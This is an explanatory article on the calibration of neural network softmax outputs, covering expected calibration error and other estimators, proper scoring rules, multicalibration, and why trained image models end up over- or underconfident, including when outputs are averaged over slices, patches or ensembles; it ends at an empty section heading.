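# Calibration of softmax probabilities in neural networks, and what happens when they are averaged across image slices, patches or models

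## What a softmax output is and what it means for it to be calibrated

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a medical scan, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most image classifiers today are neural networks. A network usually returns a positive number for every class. These numbers add up to one, and people tend to read them as probabilities. The classifier is calibrated if that reading is right, for example if about 70% of the cases given 0.7 for a class belong to that class. Trained networks often aren't calibrated. Many systems also average these numbers, over several networks or over the many images in a single scan, and present the average as a probability. Whether the average is calibrated has to be checked separately.

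### From raw scores to softmax

The last layer of a network with K classes computes K raw scores, the logits, one per class. A logit can be any real number, so it can't serve as a probability as it stands. The softmax function turns the logits z_1, …, z_K into

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

The exponential makes every number positive, and the division makes them add to one. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the largest number, and that number (here 0.67) is its confidence. Bridle recommended the function in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, a paper for a 1989 conference, so that a network's outputs would have the form of a probability distribution. He called it softmax because it keeps the order of the scores and is a smooth version of picking the largest.

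Training usually minimises the cross-entropy, which for a single example is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Bridle worked out that the slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the output for that class minus its target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. So each training step pushes the correct logit up and the others down. If the network always gives a group of cases the same outputs, and 70% of them carry one label, the pushes on that label's logit cancel when its output reaches 0.7.

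Training with cross-entropy gives reason to hope that softmax outputs are real probabilities. Averaged over the whole population, cross-entropy is lowest exactly when the outputs equal the true probability of each class given the input, a general result cited in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017).

### Why the outputs need not be frequencies

Softmax outputs are always positive and add to one, but they aren't necessarily calibrated. Doubling the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 raises the confidence from 0.67 to 0.87. The predicted class stays the same, so at most one of these two confidences can match how often the prediction is right.

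The guarantee from cross-entropy applies to the minimum over all possible functions, but training searches only one family of them. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with logistic regression, the simplest two-class relative of a softmax network. The only input, x, is spread evenly between −3 and 1 for class 0 and between −1 and 3 for class 1, and the two classes are equally common. The true probability of class 1 is therefore one half between −1 and 1, 0 below that range and 1 above it. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the best one gives a probability of about 0.8 just below x = 1, where only half the cases belong to class 1. More data wouldn't help, since this curve is already the optimum for the full distribution.

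A deep network can fit far more than an S-curve, but it minimises the loss on its training examples, not on the population. In an early paper, *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, Denker and LeCun reported numerous difficulties with building softmax into the network. They preferred to train without that constraint, then work out probabilities from the network's outputs on a separate "calibration" dataset. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects later warnings, including a 2016 remark by Gal and Ghahramani that people often mistake softmax output for model confidence.

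### What calibrated means

Write f(X) for the vector of outputs on a random case X, f(X)_k for the entry for class k, and Y for the true class. The classifier has full calibration if

P(Y = k | f(X)) = f(X)_k for every class k.

If a classifier is calibrated, then among all the cases for which it outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), 70% belong to the first class, 20% to the second and 10% to the third. The same holds for every other vector it produces.

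Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together, not of a single one. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 in which Cleve Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained on 8 of the 15 occasions with a forecast of 40 to 49%, or 53% of the time, so those forecasts were a little low.

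Full calibration is hard to achieve or verify with many classes, because few cases share the same whole vector. Gupta and Ramdas (2021) write in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* that it becomes infeasible at only four or five classes. Most work on neural networks instead uses top-label calibration, which requires only that a fraction p of all predictions with confidence p be correct. Guo and colleagues use this definition, and the expected calibration error (ECE), the usual summary of the gap between confidence and accuracy, is based on it.

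The weaker condition can hide a lot. In an example from Gupta and Ramdas, half the patients receive diagnosis 1 with confidence 0.6 and the other half receive diagnosis 2, also with confidence 0.6. Diagnosis 1 is right for 20% of the patients who get it, and diagnosis 2 is always right. Over everybody, 60% of the diagnoses are right, so the confidence is calibrated, though 0.6 is badly wrong for every patient. Something similar happens in practice. They tested a common image network, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Among predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, the average confidence matched the accuracy almost exactly, but predictions of one class were right about 20% of the time and predictions of another about 90%. (The names vary between authors. Gupta and Ramdas call the weaker condition "confidence calibration" and keep "top-label calibration"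 for a stricter one, which must hold separately for each predicted class.)

A classifier is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when its confidence is lower. If it is right on 75% of the cases to which it gives a confidence of 0.9, it is overconfident at that level. The same classifier can be underconfident at other confidence levels, so a single label sometimes doesn't describe the whole model.

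### Calibrated and useless

A predictor can be perfectly calibrated without being accurate. The standard example is a predictor that ignores its input and always outputs the base rate, the overall frequency of each class. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives a version with two equally common groups. In a medical version of this example, 90% of the patients in one group have a disease and 10% in the other do. A predictor that outputs 0.5 for everyone is perfectly calibrated, since half of all patients are ill, but it is no help because it gives the same answer for a patient who is very probably ill and one who is very probably well.

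Judging models by calibration alone is a problem in practice. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) point out in *CalArena*, a benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments, that the easiest way to calibrate any classifier is to discard its output and return the class frequencies instead.

A predictor can also be accurate but poorly calibrated. Suppose it outputs 0.99 for the first group and 0.01 for the second, when the true figures are 0.9 and 0.1. It is overconfident, but it picks the likelier answer every time, so no classifier with the same information could be more accurate.

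### Scores that measure both

A proper scoring rule is a loss that is lowest, on average, when the forecaster reports the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a higher average loss. The two most common are the log loss, also called cross-entropy, and the Brier score, which is the sum over classes of (p_k − y_k)², where p_k is the predicted probability of class k and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. With two classes, the two terms are equal, and many authors keep only one, written (p − y)².

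It is easy to check that the two-class Brier score is proper. If an event has true probability q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest at p = q. The absolute error |p − y| fails the same test. If q is 0.7, its expected value is 0.7 − 0.4p, so the best thing to report is 1. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt weather forecasters into this sort of game. He also showed that it separates skill from the base rate. In his sample of ten rain forecasts it rained three times. A constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.42 on his two-term version, and the real forecasts scored 0.19.

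The two terms on the right of the equation hint at something general. Let C be the vector of actual class frequencies among cases that receive the same output. For any strictly proper score, as Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved for any finite number of classes,

average loss = average d(f(X), C) + average e(C).

Here d measures how far the output is from the frequencies, and its average is the calibration error. The term e measures the uncertainty left once the output is known, and its average is the refinement error. The better the predictions separate cases of different classes, the smaller the refinement error. For the Brier score, d is the squared distance and e is the sum of C_k(1 − C_k). For the log loss, d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and e is the Shannon entropy.

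Here are the two groups of patients again, with four predictors, using the one-term Brier score:

| Output for the 90% group and the 10% group | Calibration error (Brier) | Refinement error (Brier) | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.0081 | 0.09 | 0.0981 | 0.470 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.441 |

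The base-rate predictor has no calibration error but still ranks last on both scores. Its refinement error is 0.16 higher than the others', and Charpentier and Fernandes Machado identify this difference as the information lost by giving everyone the same probability.

In the last two rows, the overconfident predictor has a better Brier score than the underconfident one but a worse log loss. A formula that *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) takes from older statistical work explains why. Suppose someone acts whenever the probability exceeds a threshold t, with a penalty of t for each false alarm and 1 − t for each missed case. A proper score for two classes is a weighted average of these penalties over all thresholds. The Brier score weights every threshold equally. The log loss uses the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which is very large near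 0 and 1, where an overconfident output, such as 0.99 instead of 0.9, leads to worse decisions.

The decomposition also shows how much adjusting the outputs can reduce the loss. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that the calibration error equals the largest reduction in loss that relabelling can achieve, where relabelling means replacing each output value with another. The refinement error is the loss that remains after the best relabelling. Relabelling can turn 0.99 into 0.9, but it can't separate two patients who both received 0.5. The best-known method of this kind divides all logits by one fitted number, the temperature.

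### Where averages come in, and who uses them

Systems average softmax outputs in at least three settings. In an ensemble, several networks, often with the same design but different random starting points, classify the same input, and the system reports the mean of their probabilities. A CT or MRI scan is a stack of two-dimensional images, or slices. A network built for single images can classify each slice, after which the software averages over the stack. A whole-slide image, the digital scan of a glass slide of tissue, is too large for a network to process at once, so the software cuts it into small tiles, or patches, and averages over those. The arithmetic is the same in all three settings, but the members of an ensemble receive the same input, while slices and patches show different parts of a patient, and a tumour may appear in only a few of them. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado note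 that even for ensembles, averaging calibrated probabilities does not in general give a calibrated one.

How much this matters depends on how the averaged number is used. A program may use it to choose which cases to handle alone. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis network that passes a case to a human doctor when its confidence is low. If the network is overconfident, it passes too few cases to the doctor.

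A doctor or a screening programme may compare the number with a threshold. Silva Filho and colleagues give the rule of acting when the probability exceeds the harm of a false positive divided by the combined harm of a false positive and a false negative. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.8. In cancer screening, a miss is worse than a false alarm. If it is 19 times as bad as a needless follow-up examination, the threshold is 0.05. Suppose each of 1,000 patients has an averaged output of 0.04, and 100 of them have cancer. Under the rule, none of them would be followed up. If a needless examination counts as one unit of harm, the missed cancers total 1,900 units, while examining everyone would total 900. The loss would be the same even if the system had ranked these patients perfectly against all others, because the rule compares each number with 0.05 and not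 with other patients' numbers.

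## How calibration error is measured

Calibration is a property of many predictions together, so measuring it requires grouping cases with similar predicted probabilities and comparing each group's average probability with how often the event happened in that group.

### Reliability diagrams and binned ECE

The usual check needs a labelled test set held out from training. The tester divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins (15 of equal width is a common choice) and puts each prediction into the bin that contains its confidence. The tester then computes each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, which is the fraction of predictions that were right. A plot of accuracy against average confidence is called a reliability diagram. If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

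The binned ECE condenses the diagram into one number. For n predictions, with n_b of them in bin b, it is

the sum over all bins of (n_b / n) × |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|.

Suppose a network makes ten predictions with confidence 0.9 and ten with confidence 0.6, and gets seven of each ten right. If the two groups fall into different bins, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0.1. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.15. If all twenty fall into one bin, the average confidence is 0.75 and the accuracy is 0.7, so the ECE is 0.05. The ECE is lower with one bin because the network's overconfidence at 0.9 and underconfidence at 0.6 partly cancel.

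Binned ECE estimates the true ECE, which is defined without bins. The true ECE is the average of |C − f|, where f is the model's output and C is how often the event happens among cases with exactly that output. For top-label calibration, f is the confidence and the event is that the prediction is right. Most of the theory deals with two classes, where f is the predicted probability of class 1.

### Where binned ECE goes wrong

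*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme example of dependence on the bins. There are two equally common inputs, one always in class 0 and the other always in class 1. A model that outputs 0.5 for both is calibrated. If it instead outputs 0.499 for the class 0 input and 0.501 for the class 1 input, each output belongs to only one input, so the true ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499. With an even number of equal-width bins, a boundary at 0.5 separates the two outputs and the binned ECE is also 0.499. With an odd number, both outputs fall in the middle bin and the binned ECE is 0. A deep network can have a similar problem because nearly all its outputs differ from one another. The paper also cites two earlier studies in which the number of bins could determine which of two models looked better calibrated.

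Small samples push binned ECE upwards. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network makes ten predictions at 0.7. It gets exactly seven right only about a quarter of the time, and the absolute value turns deviations in either direction into a positive gap. The expected gap is 0.11. With 1,000 predictions in the bin, it falls to 0.012 if the cases are independent, but slices from one patient's scan are not independent.

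Wide bins hide calibration errors, while narrow bins make the estimate noisier. Hanada and Futami (2026) quantify this trade-off in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*. With M equal-width bins and n cases, the binning error shrinks in proportion to 1/M, while the sampling error grows in proportion to √(M/n). The best number of bins grows in proportion to the cube root of n. With that choice, the total error shrinks in proportion to 1/∛n, so halving it takes eight times as much data. This rate holds only if C − f changes gradually with f.

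Their main subject is errors in the test labels. Suppose a doctor who labels scans marks 5% of healthy patients as ill and recognises 90% of ill ones. In a group where 10% are really ill, 13.5% get the label "ill", so a correct output of 0.1 looks too low. More scans don't remove this bias, and a majority vote among several doctors doesn't necessarily remove it either. If the error rates are known, subtracting 0.05 from the labelled frequency and dividing by 0.85 recovers the true 10%. This correction assumes that the doctor's error rates are the same at every output level, which seems doubtful if the network and the doctor find the same scans difficult.

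The usual ECE measures only the calibration of the top class. For every patient in a large group, a network might output 0.90 for "benign", 0.08 for "infection" and 0.02 for "cancer", when the true frequencies are 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. Its top-label ECE is zero, but a screening programme that follows up everyone with a predicted cancer probability above 0.05 would follow up nobody in this group, although 8% of them have cancer.

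### Better bins and kernels

A simple fix is to use equal-mass bins, whose boundaries are set so that each bin holds the same number of predictions. This prevents nearly empty bins, but some sampling error remains.

Debiasing tries to subtract the error that chance alone adds. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) tests a debiased ECE that squares the gap in each bin and subtracts an estimate of this error, a(1 − a)/(n_b − 1), where a is the bin's accuracy and n_b is its number of predictions. In the example with twenty predictions, the squared gaps are 0.04 and 0.01, which average 0.025. Subtracting the correction of 0.023 from each leaves an average of about 0.002. Nearly all of the apparent error could therefore be luck, which is reasonable with so few predictions.

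To cover the other classes, a class-wise measure repeats the calculation for each class, using the probability of that class in place of the confidence. In the cancer example it gives gaps of 0, 0.06 and 0.06. Class-wise calibration is still weaker than full calibration, because cases with the same probability for one class can have different probabilities for the others, and their errors can cancel. Measuring full calibration directly means comparing whole vectors of probabilities. In *h-calibration*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) review the difficulties and note that the data needed to control the bias of one standard estimator grow exponentially with the number of classes.

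Kernel measures do without bins. They compare every pair of cases and give more weight to pairs with similar outputs. Write y for the outcome, 1 or 0. One version is the square root of

the average over all pairs i, j of (y_i − f_i)(y_j − f_j) K(f_i, f_j),

where the kernel K is 1 for equal outputs and falls as they move apart. If a model is overconfident in some region, pairs from that region tend to have errors of the same sign, and their products add up. With the Laplace kernel, exp(−|f_i − f_j|), the twenty predictions give 0.071. The choice of kernel matters more than one might expect. Błasiok and colleagues proved that the Laplace version is small exactly when a model is close to a calibrated one, and that the common Gaussian kernel lacks this guarantee.

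### Smooth calibration error and the distance from calibration

The smooth calibration error also prevents tiny changes in the outputs from causing large jumps in the measured error. It builds on another way to write ECE. If each output f has a weight w(f) between −1 and 1, the true ECE is the largest possible average of w(f)(y − f) over all cases. The average is largest when the weight is 1 wherever the outputs are too low and −1 wherever they are too high. The smooth calibration error is the largest average possible when the weights may change only gradually, so that outputs 0.1 apart have weights at most 0.1 apart.

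In the example with twenty predictions, unrestricted weights of −1 at 0.9 and 1 at 0.6 give 0.15, the two-bin ECE. A constant weight of −1 gives 0.05, the one-bin ECE. When the weights must change gradually, the best choice is −1 at 0.9 and −0.7 at 0.6, which gives a smooth calibration error of 0.065. The model that outputs 0.499 and 0.501 has an ECE of 0.499 but a smooth calibration error of only 0.0005.

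That small value seems right, since the model is almost identical to a calibrated model that outputs 0.5. Błasiok and colleagues formalized this idea as the distance from calibration, which is the average change in the outputs needed to reach the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. Unlike ECE, this distance varies continuously with the outputs. The survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) also stresses this advantage.

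Outputs and labels alone don't determine this distance. Suppose the twenty predictions represent a large population with the same proportions. If nothing in the inputs separates right from wrong predictions within each group, the nearest calibrated predictor outputs 0.7 for everyone, an average change of 0.15. But suppose one sixth of the cases at 0.9, all of them wrong, can be picked out from the inputs. Moving those down to 0.6 makes the 0.6 group exactly 60% right. The rest of the 0.9 group is 84% right, so it moves to 0.84, and the average change is 0.05. The upper distance is therefore 0.15 and the lower distance 0.05, the largest and smallest distances compatible with the same outputs and labels.

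The smooth calibration error is tied to the lower one:

½ × lower distance ≤ smooth calibration error ≤ 2 × lower distance,

lower distance ≤ true distance ≤ upper distance ≤ 4 × √(lower distance).

A small smooth calibration error therefore implies a small true distance, but the guarantee is loose. If the smooth error is 0.01, the true distance is only guaranteed to lie between 0.005 and 0.57. Błasiok and colleagues showed that the square root is unavoidable for any measure that uses only outputs and labels. For people who want to keep their bins, they recommend adding the width of the widest bin to the binned ECE. The sum is always at least as large as the upper distance, but with 15 equal bins this adds 0.067 to every result.

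A model with a low smooth calibration error can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose it gives every ill patient a 0.49 probability of illness and every healthy patient 0.51, and the two groups are equally large. The smooth error is about 0.005, but a doctor who treats everybody above 0.5 would treat all the healthy patients and none of the ill ones. Swapping the two outputs would make every decision right. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* that such failures are possible however small the smooth error is. ECE, which is 0.51 in this example, limits how much a decision maker can lose this way, but it can't be estimated efficiently from outputs and labels. One remedy they study is adding a little random noise to the outputs before acting on them, which gives a weaker guarantee.

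If the smooth calibration error is small, a gradual adjustment of the outputs can reduce the one-term Brier score only slightly. An inequality used in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) puts the largest possible reduction between the square of the smooth error and twice the smooth error.

### V-ECE

V-ECE also measures calibration error by how much a correction would help, but it allows any correction. It builds on the 2025 result of Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues that calibration error equals the reduction in loss from the best possible remapping of the outputs. One can therefore estimate the error by fitting a recalibration function on some of the data and measuring how much it lowers the loss on the rest. Using the Brier score as the loss gives the squared error, and using the log loss gives the Kullback–Leibler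 error. Berta, Braun and colleagues extended the method to absolute gaps, and so to ECE itself, by letting the loss depend on the output being evaluated.

With two classes, the procedure splits the test set into five parts, fits a recalibration function on four of them and applies it to the fifth. For each case in the fifth part, it records y − f if the function raises the output f, and f − y if the function lowers it, where y is the label. It then does the same for the other four parts and averages all the recorded values.

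Among cases with output f, the average of y − f is C − f. The recorded values therefore average |C − f| if the function moves the output in the right direction, and −|C − f| if it moves it in the wrong direction. On average, the resulting estimate cannot exceed the true ECE, and it equals the true ECE if the function always gets the direction right, even if it moves the outputs too far. If the frequencies in the example with twenty predictions are the true ones, a function that lowers 0.9 and raises 0.6 gives 0.15, while one that lowers both gives 0.05 because it moves 0.6 in the wrong direction. The function has to be fitted on separate data. If it were fitted on the test cases, it would fit their chance errors too, and the estimate would be too high, as with binned ECE.

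The lower bound holds on average, so a single estimate can still exceed the true value. The method also replaces negative estimates with zero, which always brings them closer to the true value but means the average can slightly exceed it. No estimator can be exactly right on average in every case. The paper shows this for a model that always outputs 0.5, when class 1 has true frequency θ. The ECE is then |θ − 0.5|, which has a corner at θ = 0.5. The average of any estimate based on n labels is a polynomial in θ, which has no corners, so it can't equal the ECE for every θ.

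To compare estimators, Berta and colleagues needed classifiers whose true calibration error they knew. They took the outputs of 344 real classifiers from the CalArena benchmark, fitted a separate model of how often each class occurs at each output, and drew new labels from that model. These are the results for the absolute gap on the 176 two-class classifiers:

| Estimator | Median ratio of estimate to true ECE | Share of estimates that were too high | Total error as a share of total true ECE |
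|---|---|---|---|
| Binned ECE, equal width | 1.33 | 88% | 34% |
| Binned ECE, equal mass | 1.21 | 75% | 28% |
| Kernel regression | 2.20 | 97% | 88% |
| V-ECE | 0.84 | 27% | 22% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, and some differ slightly from those in the main text. The discrepancy affects the conclusion for squared gaps, where V-ECE is significantly better than the debiased ECE according to the main text but not significantly different from it according to the appendix.

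V-ECE's advantage is clearer with more than two classes, where it was the most accurate of five estimators on all three error measures. It still underestimated the error, with a median estimate of 70% of the true absolute error and 34% of the true squared error, so a small value is not proof that a many-class model is calibrated. On two-class problems, equal-width ECE was better at ranking models by absolute error. Its rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with the true order, compared with 0.66 for V-ECE. Binned ECE can still rank models correctly if it overstates all their errors by a similar amount. All the classifiers used tabular data, so it is uncertain how well these results apply to image networks.

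### What no estimator can do

All these estimators work well only if cases with similar outputs have similar true frequencies. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) explain in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* why an assumption like this is necessary. For example, a model's outputs might all be very close to 0.5 but never repeat. If each label is a coin toss, the model is almost perfectly calibrated. If every output value instead has a fixed label, half of them 0 and half 1 in no discernible pattern, the average squared gap is about 0.25. A test set looks the same in both cases because each output occurs only once, so any estimate must be wrong by about 0.125 or more in one of them.

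Their formal result, adapted from 2024 work by Angelopoulos and colleagues, covers every possible estimator of the squared ECE. If the outputs can take all values in some interval around c, then for any estimator and any test set size, there are populations for which the average estimate is off by c(1 − c)/2 or an amount arbitrarily close to it. This means no estimator is uniformly consistent without assumptions, although a consistent estimator does exist for any one fixed model and population.

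Chatterjee and Barber propose an estimator called rankECE. It sorts the cases by output, multiplies each case's y − f by its neighbour's, and averages the products. Chance errors in neighbouring cases are independent and cancel out over many pairs, while a shared miscalibration leaves a positive average. The method needs no bins. On average, the estimate is never too high, and it falls short by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total up-and-down movement of C − f as the output goes from 0 to 1. If V is 1 and there are 1,000 cases, the shortfall is at most 0.002. The method fails in the artificial world with fixed labels because V is enormous there. V is probably much smaller for real classifiers, but the test data can't confirm this.

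### Calibration within subgroups

Suppose a model outputs 0.7 for every patient in two equally large hospitals. The disease rate is 0.9 in the first hospital and 0.5 in the second. The overall rate is 0.7, so the model is perfectly calibrated, and every measure above would be at or near zero given enough data. But the model's output is 0.2 too low in the first hospital and 0.2 too high in the second. Relabelling can't separate patients with the same output, so the correction has to use the hospital as well. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.5 would lower the one-term Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17.

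Checking calibration within a few large groups may not be enough. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) describe a lender that gives everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the model is calibrated for the community, but members who would repay are disadvantaged. Calibration within every conceivable group would require perfect prediction, which can't be learned from a limited sample. They therefore proposed multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration within every group in a chosen family. The groups may overlap, but each must be reasonably large and simple to identify from the data, for example by a combination of four attributes. Their algorithm repeatedly corrects the predictions for miscalibrated groups, and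 it doesn't increase the squared error of an existing model.

The natural way to summarize calibration across groups is to report the error in the worst one, because a small group's error barely affects an average over all patients. If a group makes up 2% of patients and its outputs are off by 0.3, it contributes only 0.006 to that average. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also reports MaxECE, the largest binned ECE in any group. However, small groups also have the noisiest estimates, so the largest value may be mostly due to chance. In experiments on census and fundraising data, *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) found that subgroup measures were mostly noise unless they accounted for the expected chance variation. After that adjustment, the subgroup error was in most cases still significantly greater than the error for the whole population.

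Multicalibration was slow to spread in industry, partly because someone had to list the groups. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *MCGrad*, a method in use at Meta. The user names only the relevant features, such as age and country. A set of decision trees then learns to correct the model from those features and its current output, and this repeats on the corrected output until the loss on held-out data stops falling. In live tests, the method significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard recalibration curve that ignores groups, on 24 of 27 models. It also lowered the ordinary ECE on 86% of more than 120 other models. These are Meta's own results on its own systems. The method can correct only for differences that show up in the features it receives, so in the hospital example those features would have to include the hospital or something closely related to it.

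## Why trained networks give probabilities that are too high or too low

Ordinary training with cross-entropy tends to make a network overconfident. Several common changes to training push its confidence down again, sometimes too far.

### How training inflates confidence

If a training example from the first class has the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0, the prediction is already correct and the cross-entropy is 0.41. Doubling the logits cuts the loss to 0.14, and tripling them cuts it to 0.05. The loss reaches zero only at a confidence of exactly 1, which no finite logits can produce, so training can push the logits apart indefinitely.

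On new cases, larger logits can do harm. Suppose 70% of the new cases with these logits belong to the first class and 30% to the second:

| Logits | Confidence | Accuracy | Average loss on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 70% | 0.71 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 70% | 0.74 |
| 6, 3, 0 | 0.95 | 70% | 0.95 |

If a network had to give the same logits to every example in a group, training would settle at the true label frequencies for that group. But a large network can tell individual training examples apart and fit each label separately. Karandikar, Cain and colleagues point out in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* that a network that has memorized its training set is both perfectly accurate and perfectly calibrated on it, because it is almost certain of every answer and every answer is right. Its overconfidence appears only on new data.

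Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer ResNet, a type of network with shortcut connections between layers, trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. At epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), they cut the training step size to a tenth, and both the error rate and the log loss on test images dropped immediately. After that, the error rate kept falling, from 29% to 27%, but the log loss rose, which means the network's probabilities got worse even as it classified more images correctly.

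In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a ResNet, a vision transformer and the language model Llama3-8B. In each, the ECE on validation data reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only a little. For the ResNet, which they trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, the minimum came at epoch 60. They split the images by the network's confidence at that epoch. With further training, its confidence on the uncertain images rose until it almost matched its confidence on the certain ones.

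They also tested whether keeping the early uncertainty helps, by penalizing a network for drifting from a saved early version of itself. On CIFAR-100, this cut a ResNet's ECE from 0.092 to 0.013. When they used a later, more accurate version as the reference, the ECE only fell to 0.062. So the benefit seems to come largely from the early model's uncertainty, not just from having a reference model.

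### Old and new networks in 2017

Overconfidence became a well-known problem through the 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues. They recall that a 2005 study by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found neural networks to be typically well calibrated on two-class problems. To see what had changed, they compared LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, with much deeper networks. Here are the ECEs before any correction, with 15 bins:

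| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 0.030 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet, 40 layers | 0.033 | 0.104 |
| Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 0.045 | 0.150 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 0.046 | 0.165 |

On CIFAR-100, LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy. Most of the networks tested, including various designs and several text models, had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10. One exception was a ResNet trained to read house numbers, with an ECE of 0.004. It was wrong on only 2% of the images, which left little room for overconfidence, because the ECE of a network that is overconfident at every confidence level can't exceed its error rate.

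They then varied one feature at a time. Adding layers to a ResNet, or filters to each layer, raised the ECE substantially on CIFAR-100, even where it reduced the error rate. This fits the mechanism above, since a larger network can reach a lower training loss, which requires higher confidence.

By contrast, increasing weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights a little at every training step, kept improving the calibration of the 110-layer ResNet well past the point where accuracy was best. Developers who tune weight decay for accuracy alone will therefore tend to use too little of it for good calibration. Batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard mean and spread, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. The reason is less clear, and Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown that any of these features causes miscalibration.

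### Later vision models

The 2017 results suggested that calibration would get worse as networks grew larger and more accurate. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 image models from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* and found that this trend mostly didn't hold. On ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes), several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the older networks. Two of the best were MLP-Mixer and the Vision Transformer (ViT), which treats an image as a sequence of patches. Neither uses convolutions, the sliding filters in a ResNet.

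Within most model families, larger models still had a slightly higher ECE. The largest ViT had an ECE of 0.017 and an error rate of 11.8%, while a smaller one had an ECE of 0.010 and an error rate of 19.4%. When Minderer and colleagues let the models pass uncertain cases to a human for a fixed penalty, the more accurate model had the lower total penalty in nearly all realistic settings.

The amount of pretraining data explained little of the difference in calibration. Versions of the smallest model in BiT, a ResNet family, were pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After temperature scaling, which corrects the probabilities with a fitted temperature, their expected calibration errors (ECEs) were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. Longer pretraining made models more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. The researchers suspected that architecture matters most, though they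 didn't isolate its effect.

Comparisons like these also depend on the choice of bins. Among the BiT models, those with higher error rates had higher ECE with one number of bins but lower ECE with another. The differences between model families were more robust and mostly remained under the Brier score and the log loss.

Newer vision models can give probabilities that are too low. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six models on ImageNet and found that the three newest, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of the images but had an ECE of 0.094, while an older ViT was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 0.038. Fitting one temperature per model lowered the ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively, so most of ConvNeXt's calibration error was due to general underconfidence.

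This pattern did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues further trained (fine-tuned) four of the designs on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin images and retinal scans. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. A model's calibration on ImageNet therefore doesn't reliably predict its calibration on medical images. The experiments also don't show why the new models are underconfident on ImageNet. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, data augmentation and regularization as possible causes, but separating their effects would require large-scale training runs.

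Models such as CLIP and SigLIP compare an image with a text description of each class and return similarity scores. Their confidence depends heavily on how these scores are scaled before the softmax, and someone has to choose or fit that scale. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that a softmax over the raw scores is nearly uniform. For example, if the best of 1,000 classes has a similarity of 0.3 and all the others have 0.2, the softmax gives the best class a probability of only 0.0011. If the scores are first divided by a temperature of 0.01, that probability rises to 0.96.

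### Training choices that lower confidence

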